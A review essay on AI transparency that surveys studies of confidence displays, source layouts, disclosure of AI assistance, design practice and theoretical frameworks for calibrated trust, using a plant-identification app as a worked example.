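In the first column, the user understands the confidence number correctly but still encounters three times as many mistakes as expected. Only the developer can fix this, by comparing the app's confidence with its results. In the second column, the number is accurate, so correcting the model would not help.

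The two errors can also cancel out. Regular users of the overconfident app might learn that 90% means about 70%. If the developer then corrected the figure without telling them, they might keep discounting it and start rejecting good identifications. Anyone who corrects one error therefore needs to test for the other.

### What models know and what users think they know

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared users' judgements with the models' own confidence, which the researchers read directly from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer.

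They used two measures. The first, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

For example, a model might be 90% confident in each of 100 answers and get 70 right, and 60% confident in each of another 100 and get 60 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. However, a system that shows 70% confidence beside every answer and is right 70% of the time has an error of zero, even though its scores don't help users tell which answers are wrong.

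The second measure, which covers this, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The measure captures much of what Lee and See call resolution.

The researchers gave 301 Americans 40 questions each, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia. In the first experiment, participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the probability that it was right. On the second measure, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information the models had about their own reliability did not reach the participants.

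Participants were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by being too confident. They had some reason to guess high if they were used to better answers, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. This does not explain why participants also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

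In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths, saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Participants were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty or wrote a longer explanation, but longer explanations made them no better at picking out the right answers. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words.

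The models wrote each kind of statement whether or not it was warranted. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, a few words at the start of an answer made participants both better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Participants did no better on the multiple-choice questions when the model's wording was honest, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct it. Decisions had not improved with the census predictions either. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, users who doubt an answer can look it up, so honest wording may be more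 useful in daily life.

In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers suggests that chatbots can be trained to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. This is plausible, but nobody in the study used such a chatbot, because the researchers did the matching afterwards in the data. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are also several generations old.

### Confidence labels in chatbots

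*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how ordinary users interpret such displays. The study combined interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with Americans who already used AI.

In the interviews, eight people aged 16 to 29 looked at several mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about medication. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. These are failures of the second step, and a more accurate score would not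 prevent them.

The survey covered 1,000 adults. About 95% said they verified chatbots' answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common methods. When asked where it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% chose health and 42% chose role-playing and games. These answers are self-reported, and people may be less careful in practice than they say.

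In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. It explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a maximum dose about three times too high. The researchers also varied what accompanied it:

- nothing
- a small label reading high or low confidence
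- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some form of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right and wrong answers showed almost the same gap, also averaging 3.77 and 3.62. A few words about confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true, and high confidence made wrong answers more believable as well as right ones.

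Trust changed with the displayed confidence but did not become better calibrated. It could hardly have improved, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore tests whether people respond to confidence displays, not whether accurate displays help them. The averages suggest that if every right answer had come with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, the gap in trust between them would have been roughly 0.30 points instead of 0.15. People would have been twice as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still poor at it.

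The type of display mattered even less. Before learning the right answer, people trusted the chatbot most when it showed the small label and least when it showed the percentage, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. Source icons with a sentence about confidence made people feel better informed than the bubble did. Several displays did not differ reliably from showing nothing.

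Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been right, and the differences between displays disappeared. Among people who had seen some form of confidence display, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell further if the wrong answer had come with high confidence. This gives companies a reason to err towards showing low confidence, though users who see "low confidence" beside most right answers will soon learn to ignore it.

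First impressions can still cause harm. People do not need a clue once they know the answer, but chatbots do not normally tell them afterwards whether an answer was right, so someone could take the wrong dose based on a first impression.

The experiment probably understates how much good displays could help. Participants had no reason to act on the answer, could not open the sources and saw only one example, so they had no chance to learn how reliable the label was. But displays can also have drawbacks when researchers measure behaviour. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

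### Where to put the sources

Links to sources have worked better. In the experiment with the fictional system Theta, they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But links can only help people who look at them, and several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees admitted to skipping them when in a hurry. Others had followed links to pages that did not exist. They wanted the chatbot to quote the passage it had used, so they could compare it with the answer without leaving the conversation.

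He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, tested whether it matters how a chatbot lays out its sources. They asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay, for example on universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Each person had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources. Everyone could see each source's title, website and an excerpt, but in one of four places: behind a button, on a card that appeared when the pointer rested on a citation, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar level with the text that the source supported.

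The layout had no significant effect on trust or on how transparent people thought the chatbot was, but it changed how they used the sources. People with the sidebar moved the pointer over 33 source cards on average, compared with five for people who had to press a button. But people with the button spent the most time reading sources, a total of 69 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for people with pop-up cards. Easy access encouraged people to skim. In every group, people opened fewer than one source per message.

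A language model then scored the essays for critical thinking, such as how well they combined evidence from several sources. Compared with the button, the sidebar went with lower scores when the chatbot cited few sources and higher scores when it cited many. He and Liu estimate the difference in the overall score as roughly:

sidebar minus button = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations shown

The sidebar therefore overtakes the button at about 18 citations, an approximate figure because the published numbers are rounded. The average participant saw around 26. This suggests that a persistent sidebar is worth the space for research but would distract readers from a quick answer with two links. It is another case of reflective transparency competing with transparency-in-use. People with pop-up cards often went straight back to writing after adding a citation, while people with the sidebar tended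 to keep looking at sources.

He and Liu did not measure whether writers noticed false claims, and they report no results for people who saw no sources. A higher essay score is only indirect evidence of better calibration.

### Measuring the clarity of a description

Confidence scores and sources accompany a single answer, but companies also have to describe the whole system, and regulators would benefit from a way to measure how well they do it. Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) tried to automate that measurement in *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*. They define "disclosive transparency" as truth and clarity in communicating how an AI system functions. They divide it into replicability, which is how much a description contains of the information needed to rebuild the system, and style-appropriateness, which is how easily a member of the public could understand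 the description.

To score style, they compared two language models, one trained further on academic papers and one trained only on general text from the web:

style score = −Σ log(probability of word in academic text / probability of word in general text)

A word that is ten times as probable in academic text lowers the score by about 2.3. The two replicability measures use short summaries of systems that also have a full technical paper. One has a language model write out the paper from the summary, then calculates how much of the information in the real paper's three-word sequences the model recovered. The other finds the closest match in the summary for each sentence in the paper.

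They tried these measures on 55 summaries of language software intended for the public, such as translation tools and news readers, which four doctoral students also rated. Summaries with higher style scores tended to be rated better at explaining what the system was for (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those from which the model recovered more tended to be rated better at explaining how the system worked (0.31) and what data it used (0.28). These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. The measures might help to sort thousands of descriptions, but it would be unfair to use them to decide whether one company had complied with a rule.

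Ten crowd workers then read each summary. The more accessible its style, the better they felt they understood what the system did and how it worked, but they were no better at recalling phrases from the summary. Summaries that explained the system's purpose well also made readers feel they understood how it worked. Saxon and colleagues call this connection illusory, because even a detailed account of the problem of translating French into Arabic does not explain how the software does it. Summaries that did explain how the system worked did not have this effect.

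Readers also trusted a system's purpose slightly more when the model could recover more of the paper, but the study did not compare trust with the systems' performance. With 55 summaries and many possible correlations, some of these results may be due to chance. Still, the gap between feeling informed and being informed suggests that asking people whether an info card is clear may not show whether it informed them.

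### Admitting that AI helped

Unlike the other disclosures, a notice that AI helped to write a report or mark an essay also affects the reputation of the person who gives it. In the 13 experiments that Ober described, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that such notices reduced trust in many settings, including the work of professors, analysts and investment funds. They attribute this to a feeling that the work was less legitimate. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory eliminated the loss of trust.

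Purcell and colleagues found no such penalty in their experiment with real money, but both results may be right. They studied messages between strangers, while most of Schilke and Reimann's settings involve professional work, where people may feel owed a person's own effort. People may also report less trust without acting on it.

When disclosing AI assistance makes readers warier of a report, their trust becomes better calibrated if AI-assisted reports contain more mistakes than others. If such reports contain fewer, the disclosure misleads readers even though it is true. Comparing trust with and without a notice cannot show which is the case, because it does not measure the quality of the reports.

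Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. Suppose that admitting it lowers a client's trust in a consultant by 10 points and being found out lowers it by 20. If trust is all the consultant cares about, they will lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of being found out is below one half. A voluntary disclosure rule would then mostly penalise honest consultants, while a compulsory one would at least spread the loss of trust to everyone who uses AI and obeys the rule.

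## What designers, builders and affected people say and do

People in companies and hospitals have to decide what to explain or disclose before there is anything to test, and they often rely on what colleagues and users say they need. Interviews, workshops and surveys show how people make this decision, but they are weaker evidence of whether the decision was good, because people can ask for information and then ignore it.

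### Explaining a fitness app's training plans

In *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (2018), Eiband, Schneider and colleagues describe six months spent adding explanations to the Freeletics Bodyweight Coach, an app that gives each user a new training plan every week. Some users imagined that human coaches wrote the plans, and asked customer service to have the coaches take more account of their preferences. Others, given short workouts to help them recover, did two or three days' training in one session, which can cause injury.

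Published advice was little help because it conflicted. Some researchers recommended explaining as much as possible, while others had found that full explanations made users less confident and spoiled their enjoyment. Four university researchers therefore developed a five-stage process with two designers, a product manager and a sports scientist from the company.

The team began with an expert mental model, a simplified account of what the software considers. The software's developers explained the algorithm in a workshop and later corrected the team's summary. The two most influential factors were the user's performance class and a twelve-week cycle that alternates hard training with recovery. The app puts each user in one of nine performance classes by comparing their workout times with those of similar people.

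The second stage was to find out what users believed. The team recruited 14 active users in a city park, interviewed them and asked them to draw how they thought the app worked. Most guessed that age, gender and past workout times had some influence. None knew that the app used six months of workout times to set their performance class. They also didn't know about the training cycle, and some took easy workouts as a sign of a poor plan.

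To decide which of these gaps to fill, the team asked 11 people to sort 19 cards by how interesting and helpful they were. Some cards said only that a factor affected the plan, while others explained how. The four most popular cards all explained how, and they covered performance class, training focus, workout times and the training cycle. The team added these topics to what users already understood correctly to form the target mental model, which is the understanding the new design should give people.

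In the fourth stage, the team and other employees sketched ideas, voted on them and built two clickable prototypes that followed the company's style rules. Both showed a short explanation first and more detail on another screen.

Finally, 16 active users each tried one prototype and answered questions about how the app chose their workouts. All 16 gave correct or mostly correct answers about workout times, 15 did so about the training cycle and 14 about performance classes. Fourteen found the explanations interesting and informative, but screen recordings showed that several people overlooked the buttons that led to the details.

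Comparing the expert's model with the users' models is the most valuable part of this process. Users cannot ask for an explanation of a training cycle they have never heard of, so a survey of what they wanted could have missed the misunderstanding most likely to injure them. The evaluation is less convincing because it tested people just after they had seen the explanations and did not measure whether users of the new design stopped squeezing three workouts into one day.

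### What designers do with a guidebook

Few teams can spend six months on explanations, so many start from published guidelines. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used Google's *People + AI Guidebook*. Most were designers or product managers, and 16 worked at Google. They came from 23 product teams at 14 organisations.

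The researchers mainly expected to hear how the guidebook had influenced products, but participants had also found other uses for it:

- They taught colleagues with it. One gave a talk based on it to between 60 and 80 designers and product managers.
- They used it as a benchmark for their own guidelines, which 11 of the 23 teams had written.
- They took a shared vocabulary from it for discussions with engineers and data scientists.
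- They cited it to win arguments. One product manager found that a recommendation tied to a guideline was a stronger pitch than a personal opinion.

User researchers also cited the guidebook when data scientists asked whether findings from a few interviews would generalise. Citing it may help a good recommendation succeed, but the guidebook contains little of the evidence behind its advice, so a citation can settle an argument without adding evidence. One team did better when a colleague asked whether explanations were a priority for the first version of a product, because its designers made a few mock-ups and tested them with users.

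Participants referred most often to the chapter on explainability and trust. They used "trust" for several problems, including users not understanding what a system could do, users understanding but doubting it would work, and biased or wrong outputs. An explanation might solve the first problem, but fixing biased or wrong outputs requires a better model. Few participants used the chapter on data, because most worked with models that someone else had trained.

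The guidebook left three main needs unmet. Participants wanted more help finding problems that AI could usefully solve. One data science team had been trying to predict when all of a search's results would load, until user research showed that people cared only about the first three results. Participants also wanted examples from their own fields, since advice for a chatbot may not suit a voice assistant. And they wanted to know how to measure whether following the guidelines had improved a product. They mostly tracked figures such as adoption, satisfaction and engagement, which could all rise while users accepted more wrong outputs.

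Weisz and colleagues describe similar effects from IBM's principles for generative AI. They introduced the principles to ten product teams and taught 62 people to carry out a heuristic evaluation, using a recently released IBM product. They report that their materials improved colleagues' knowledge of AI and gave designers more credibility.

Both accounts come partly from people with a stake in the guidelines. Two of Yildirim's co-authors had helped develop Google's guidebook, although they did not conduct the interviews. The study recruited only people who had used the guidebook, so it can't show how many designers gave up on it or never opened it.

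### What builders of multi-agent systems want to see

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide up a task and pass messages to one another. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built such systems from language models and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as designer or product manager.

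Participants meant different things by transparency. Several wanted to see what each agent was doing, what information it had at that moment, and which tool it had chosen and why, so they could find the source of an error. This is close to what Creel calls run transparency. Others wanted to tell users what a system could not do, publish code so outsiders could reproduce results, or keep records for auditors. One participant thought it was too early to design transparency for users at all.

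They also disagreed about how to show agents at work. One suggested a group chat if the agents exchange messages freely and a diagram if they follow a fixed business process. Another objected that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents message each other. A third pointed out that agents produce so many messages that people struggle to keep track of them. A complete log might therefore not help readers unless they can jump to the step where something went wrong.

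The "catch-22" comes from one participant, who believed that transparency is essential for lasting trust but that potential adopters first want proof that the system works. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because such proof is information about the system's performance, which Lee and See consider one of the bases of appropriate trust. Timing is the harder problem, since developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong, as another participant observed. If an agent deletes the wrong files before anyone has set up a log, nobody can record why afterward. Developers therefore need to keep records from the start, even if they design the display later.

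These interviews are better evidence of what builders need than of what users need. The participants used their own systems, but they knew far more about them than most users would.

### Who made the mushroom app?

For *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?* (2024), Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt held three focus groups in 2021 with a total of 26 members of the public, half of them students. Participants discussed screenshots of three fictitious apps, which recommended investments, identified mushrooms and chose music to suit the user's voice and mood.

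People wanted reasons for individual results in all three apps, but they did not think reasons were enough. For the investment and mushroom apps, where mistakes could have serious consequences, they also asked who had made the app, what data it used and whether an independent body had checked it. The mushroom app used the words "I don't recommend it" to advise against eating something, and one participant asked whether "I" was a neighbour who had scanned a few pictures from an encyclopaedia or the German Society for Mushroom Research.

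It is sensible to ask who made the mushroom app, because someone who can't identify mushrooms can't judge an explanation about gills and stems but can judge whether an organisation is likely to know about mushrooms. The organisation's name is only indirect evidence, since a respected society could lend its logo to an app it never tested. Nobody asked who had made the music app, because people could hear for themselves whether it worked. They were concerned about what would happen to recordings of their voices.

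The moderators never asked directly what transparency meant, so some of these requests may concern safety or privacy more generally. The user study *Trust in Transparency* (2025) also found technical explanations insufficient. Its participants often doubted that such explanations were relevant or clear, even when accurate. One was unsure what the confidence scores meant, and another lost trust after noticing that the system treated similar incomes inconsistently.

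### What a hospital panel would require

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals for *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*. Between 20 and 29 people attended each one, including health professionals, software developers, administrators, patients, carers and medical students.

All 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. Since 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, at least nine of those 13 must have done so. General approval of transparency is therefore a poor guide to what people need, and their choices between specific measures are more informative.

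In the second workshop, participants sorted possible measures into essential, useful and accessory, regardless of whether the hospital could provide them. In later workshops, they rated the minimum transparency they would require on each measure before accepting AI for five uses, from a public chatbot to treatment recommendations. The table shows some of the results.

| Measure | Rated essential | Average minimum required (1 to 10) |
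|---|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision | 84% | 8.24 |
| The model's confidence | 68% | 8.66 |
| The factors that determined the output | 68% | 8.56 |
| Documentation of training data | 68% | 7.63 |
| Notice that AI is in use | 60% | 8.20 |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% | 8.10 |
| Environmental impact of training | 4% | 3.86 |

Human review ranked first in the card sort but below confidence and the determining factors in the ratings. Neither ranking is very reliable. The percentages are consistent with a group of 25 people, in which case the difference between 84% and 68% is only four people. Individual ratings also varied widely, so gaps of less than half a point mean little. Environmental information was more clearly a low priority. It ranked last both times, though it was far behind only in the ratings, about two points below the next lowest measure.

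Participants required more transparency as AI became more involved in care, from an average of 6.5 for the chatbot to 7.7 for treatment recommendations. A 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and cannot do made no detectable difference to their requirements.

Human review is closer to Walmsley's contestability than to understanding how a system works. Its value also depends on the reviewer's judgment. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a randomised study in which biased AI predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not prevent this. A doctor who reviews a decision after seeing the AI's answer could be misled in the same way, so it would be safer to let the doctor assess the case first.

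People may support a principle and still object to what it would involve in practice. In the last workshop, the panel considered 151 concrete proposals, accepted 79 as they stood and rejected two. One of the rejected proposals was to record AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan, although 60% had rated notice of AI use as essential. Participants also became less keen on offering a human contact in the highest-stakes uses, because they doubted it was feasible.

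### Users and builders disagree about what is available

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers, and held a focus group with 20 users. Only 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used had each one. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who reported having the feature. A feature rated 80 that 45% reported having would therefore have a gap of 35 points. The average gap was 35 points for users and 17 for builders.

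A gap of 35 has no clear meaning by itself, because it subtracts a share of people from a rating. The difference between the groups is more informative, and it comes mostly from what they believed was available, since all three rated nearly everything important. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders have more influence over which features companies develop. Builders may also know where to look. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, documents in which developers describe an AI system and its limits, compared with 73% of builders. Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether independent audits were available.

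Respondents also chose the three most useful features for particular tasks. Information about what the system should and should not be used for was chosen by 12% of users for a low-stakes task and 44% for a health query. Builders became more interested in topics such as training data and audits when they had to choose between AI models. A single standard display would therefore suit some tasks badly, even for the same person.

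A third of policymakers considered disclosure of AI involvement a priority, but only about one in seven users and builders did. Such disclosure is the main subject of Article 50 of the AI Act. The lower figure is a weak argument against disclosure notices, because someone who mistakes a chatbot for a member of staff has no reason to ask for a notice.

### What people ask for and what they use

Asking people what they need can show what puzzles them, which terms they misunderstand and which proposals they would refuse, but their answers are a less reliable guide to how they will behave. Werz and colleagues cite research on the "privacy paradox", in which people say they care a great deal about privacy but show little concern for it when they use online services. The table compares some requests for transparency with what people did in tests.

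| Request | Evidence that people want it | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | A gap of 55 points among users surveyed by Smith and colleagues | High confidence made right and wrong answers more believable (Warren and colleagues) |
| Sources | 72% of users chose them for a low-stakes task in the same survey | People opened fewer than one source per message (He and Liu) |
| Reasons for an output | 68% of the hospital panel rated them essential | People agreed more with right and wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) |
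| Detailed explanations | The most popular cards in the fitness app study | Several people overlooked the buttons that led to them |
| Human review | 84% of the hospital panel rated it essential | None of these studies tested it |

People may still be right about what they want, despite these differences. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so low use may be a reason to make sources easier to check rather than to remove them. People who overlooked a button in the fitness app may have wanted the details but not known where to find them. Accurate confidence scores might help more than the arbitrary ones in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

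Requests for reasons are harder to interpret. People may want a reason to check an output, or because having one makes them more comfortable accepting it. An interviewer would probably hear the same request in both cases, but an explanation that makes people more comfortable could worsen overreliance.

Bjelogrlic's team plans to add the measures its panel accepted to AI tools already in use at the hospital, then measure how appropriately people rely on those tools. If the researchers also record clinicians' own judgements before showing them the AI's output, they could find out whether the measures help clinicians reject the AI's mistakes.

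## Whether guidelines and theories of transparency can be unified

Designers have rules for transparency that they can check a screen against, but little explanation of why the rules should work. Philosophers and communication researchers have theories of what transparency is, but designers can rarely use these to decide what to put on the screen. Between 2020 and 2023, five groups of researchers tried to connect the rules with the theories.

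How far attempts to unify guidelines and theories of transparency have succeeded depends on what counts as unification. It could mean a shared vocabulary, so that people use the same words for the same things and can tell when they disagree. It could also mean a shared method, which would give every design team the same steps for deciding what to show, to whom, and how to test it. Or it could mean a single theory that explains what makes every kind of transparency work, from which designers could derive guidelines and predict which displays will help.

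### From a definition to a list of rules

The most direct approach is to define transparency and derive rules from the definition. Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020) do this in *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* for systems that personalise what people see, such as film recommenders. They define transparency as a practice of system design that centres on giving users understandable information, especially about why and how a system produces its results. They turn this definition into nine best practices and then a checklist of 23 questions for designers.

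The researchers tried the checklist on Facebook, Netflix, YouTube, Spotify and Amazon. For Facebook, they answered six questions with "yes", 11 with "partial" and six with "no". None of the ten questions about how Facebook processes data or what users can control got a "yes". For example, Facebook told users which data it collected for personalisation, but not what models it used. The scores are rough because the researchers filled in the answers themselves, but a designer could see at once from them which parts of the product to work on.

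The rules follow from the definition less closely than they appear to. Two of the nine practices concern control, such as letting users choose between kinds of personalisation, while the definition covers only information. One best practice includes telling users how accurately the model performed in tests, but none of the 23 questions in the checklist is about accuracy. A recommender could therefore get a "yes" on every question and still violate Microsoft's rule G2, which requires telling users how often the system is wrong.

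Schelenz and colleagues also suggest that designers may have to personalise transparency, because people differ in what they can understand. But if a system decides what to reveal to each user, users may want those decisions explained too.

Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, start from a broader idea. They treat transparency as a virtue of organisations, as a relation between those who give information and those who receive it, and as part of a system of institutions that can act on it. Their nine principles cover three phases:

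- When designing a system, developers should plan for transparency from the start, consider the whole decision process and suit the information to its audience.
- When informing people about it, they should explain what data the system uses and how, which criteria it applies and why these are justified, and what the risks are.
- When managing it, the organisation should allow audits, answer questions and publish regular reports.

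The model for this is privacy by design, a set of broad principles from the 1990s that later became a requirement of EU data protection law.

The principles fill some gaps in the companies' guidelines. Under Microsoft's rule G11, designers should make clear why a system did something, while Felzmann and colleagues also want to know whether the reason was acceptable. One of their examples is software that sets police priorities based on the number of drug arrests in each area. The police could truthfully explain that a neighbourhood gets more patrols because it has more arrests, but residents could still object that the extra patrols lead to the extra arrests.

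However, an evaluator can check few of these principles by looking at a screen. An evaluator can easily see whether a company gives a phone number for a qualified person, but not whether the company planned for transparency from the beginning. Felzmann and colleagues call their framework a tool for reflection, not a methodology in the narrow sense, and acknowledge that practitioners have yet to test its value. They also suggest that the best level of transparency is as much as people want. This seems doubtful, since users of the fitness app did not know enough to ask about its training cycle.

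### Starting from users' questions and judgements

Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, begin with what users might ask. They collected questions from 222 papers on eight overlapping ideas, including explainability, intelligibility and scrutability, and used them to build a framework with three parts:

- The user's mindset is what they want to know. It is utilitarian if they have a practical goal, interpretive if they want to make sense of an experience, and critical if they are asking whether the system is fair, ethical or lawful.
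- Involvement is how they find out, either actively, by experimenting with the system or correcting it, or passively, by receiving information.
- The knowledge outcome is what they learn, which may concern one output, the process behind it, how to interact with the system, or its wider background.

The framework is useful because people can ask the same question for different reasons. A hiker who asks why a plant app called a leaf a maple may want to take a better photo, or may be puzzled because the app gave a different answer yesterday. A botanist may ask because they suspect the developers neglected plants from other continents. G11 applies in all three cases, but each needs a different answer.

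Eiband and colleagues also use the framework to look for gaps in Microsoft's 18 guidelines. They consider most of the guidelines utilitarian and two, on social norms and social biases, critical. Mindsets also affect how to test a design. A laboratory experiment suits a practical goal, but researchers may have to observe daily life to study how people interpret a system, and consult surveys, news coverage or legal texts to study how people criticise it. The framework does not predict which answer will help, and Eiband and colleagues intended it mainly for researchers. They say its use by designers still needs validation.

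Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, come closer to a theory, because their MATCH model describes how a system's qualities lead to a user's trust. An AI model's trustworthiness rests on its ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process, which correspond to performance, purpose and process in Lee and See's account. Users judge these qualities from cues, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate or a sleek design. Some users examine a cue carefully, while others lack the knowledge or motivation and use a rule of thumb, for example that a system that provides explanations must be capable.

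Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects the model's real qualities, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. They apply this test to an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and their doctors. A list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis should help a doctor, who can check the reasoning, but it may make a patient trust the app merely because it gave reasons. This fits the experiments in which explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The difference between doctors and patients may also explain why following G11 could help one audience but mislead another.

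For patients, Liao and Sundar have more confidence in doctors' ratings of the app and in a certificate from the company's internal review board. They think patients have good grounds to defer to the board's authority. But whether they do depends on the board, because one that approved everything would issue the same certificate.

Liao and Sundar also want companies to use expensive cues, an idea from theories of signalling in biology. A signal is reliable if sending it isn't worthwhile for those with less of the advertised quality. This requires the signal to cost them more than it costs others, so a high cost for everyone isn't enough. Suppose users' trust is worth £100,000 to the maker of a plant app. Passing an outside audit costs the maker of an accurate app £20,000, but costs the maker of a poor one £200,000 because it has to fix the app first. Only the accurate app's maker will pay,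 so users can infer that an app that has passed is accurate. A polished explanation screen costs either company £50,000, so both will buy one and users will learn nothing from its presence. Liao and Sundar rate such screens as more expensive than accuracy figures, but this doesn't make the screens more reliable signals.

MATCH also covers trust as an attitude but not reliance, so a team using it would still need to measure whether people accepted fewer wrong outputs.

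*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a standard for judging any disclosure. It should be user-appropriate (understandable in content, style and detail), user-centred (helping to explain what people observe when they use the system) and honest (true, as comprehensive as necessary and free of any intent to deceive). A list of a model's training settings might be honest but useless to a hiker, and a company could use it to overwhelm people.

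These requirements can conflict. The explanation "The app looks at leaf shape" is easy to understand but incomplete, and the standard leaves designers to decide how much more to explain. Mei and colleagues recognise a deeper conflict, in which users may want to judge whether a system is trustworthy while the company that deploys it may want to lead them into some action. Both could approve of the same explanation without agreeing on its purpose.

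### A plant app as a test case

The table applies the guidelines and kinds of transparency to an app that identifies plants from photos. The interface elements and figures are invented, though some adapt Google PAIR's example of such an app.

| Kind of transparency | Guideline that serves it | Interface element | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: abilities | Microsoft's G1 | "Identifies 400 plants from their leaves. Cannot identify fungi." | Users can tell which of ten photos the app could identify |
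| Information: reliability | Microsoft's G2 | "Wrong about 1 leaf in 10, or 1 in 4 in poor light." | Small gap between the mistakes users expect and those the app makes |
| Data | Google's advice on general explanations | "75% of our training photos show North American plants." | Users elsewhere reject more wrong names but no more right ones |
| Model | Google's advice on general explanations | "Compares colour and leaf shape." | Users can predict which photos it will get wrong |
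| Decision | Microsoft's G11 | "Not a maple, because it does not have five points", with photos of similar leaves | Larger gap between the shares of right and wrong names accepted |
| Transparency-in-use | Microsoft's rules on efficiency | One tap opens the camera and names the plant | Less time and fewer slips per photo |
| Material | **None** | Yearly electricity use on a settings page | Unclear, though an auditor could check the figure |
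| Transformational | **None** | A monthly quiz without the app's help | Users can name as many common plants unaided after a year as before |

Guidelines and theory fit together well in the first five rows because each supplies something the other lacks. The guideline specifies what the designer should convey, and the theory of trust calibration provides a test of whether it helped. G11, for example, does not include a way to recognise a successful explanation.

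The company guidelines discussed earlier have no rule about the resources the app uses or its effects on users' skills. A rule such as "Make clear how much energy the system uses" would easily fill the first gap, but it is less clear what a hiker would do with that information. The second gap is harder to fill because users' skills change over months. The company would have to test people's knowledge of plants as well as display facts about the app.

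The app could also prompt hikers to name a plant before it gave its own answer. This might preserve their skills, and it could reduce overreliance, as similar designs did in the experiment on healthier meals. But it would make the app slower and more annoying to use.

The table is for an ordinary hiker. A botanist could use the reason about the leaf's points to catch a mistake, while someone who has never looked closely at a leaf might just find it impressive. A complete table would therefore need a column for the audience and many more rows.

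### Fluent use and inspection

A hiker using a plant-identification app needs a berry's name at once if their child is reaching for it. Showing percentages, reasons and comparison photos first would delay the name, so the app cannot offer both the fastest answer and the fullest inspection at that moment. Andrada and colleagues propose offering the two at different times, as with route planning.

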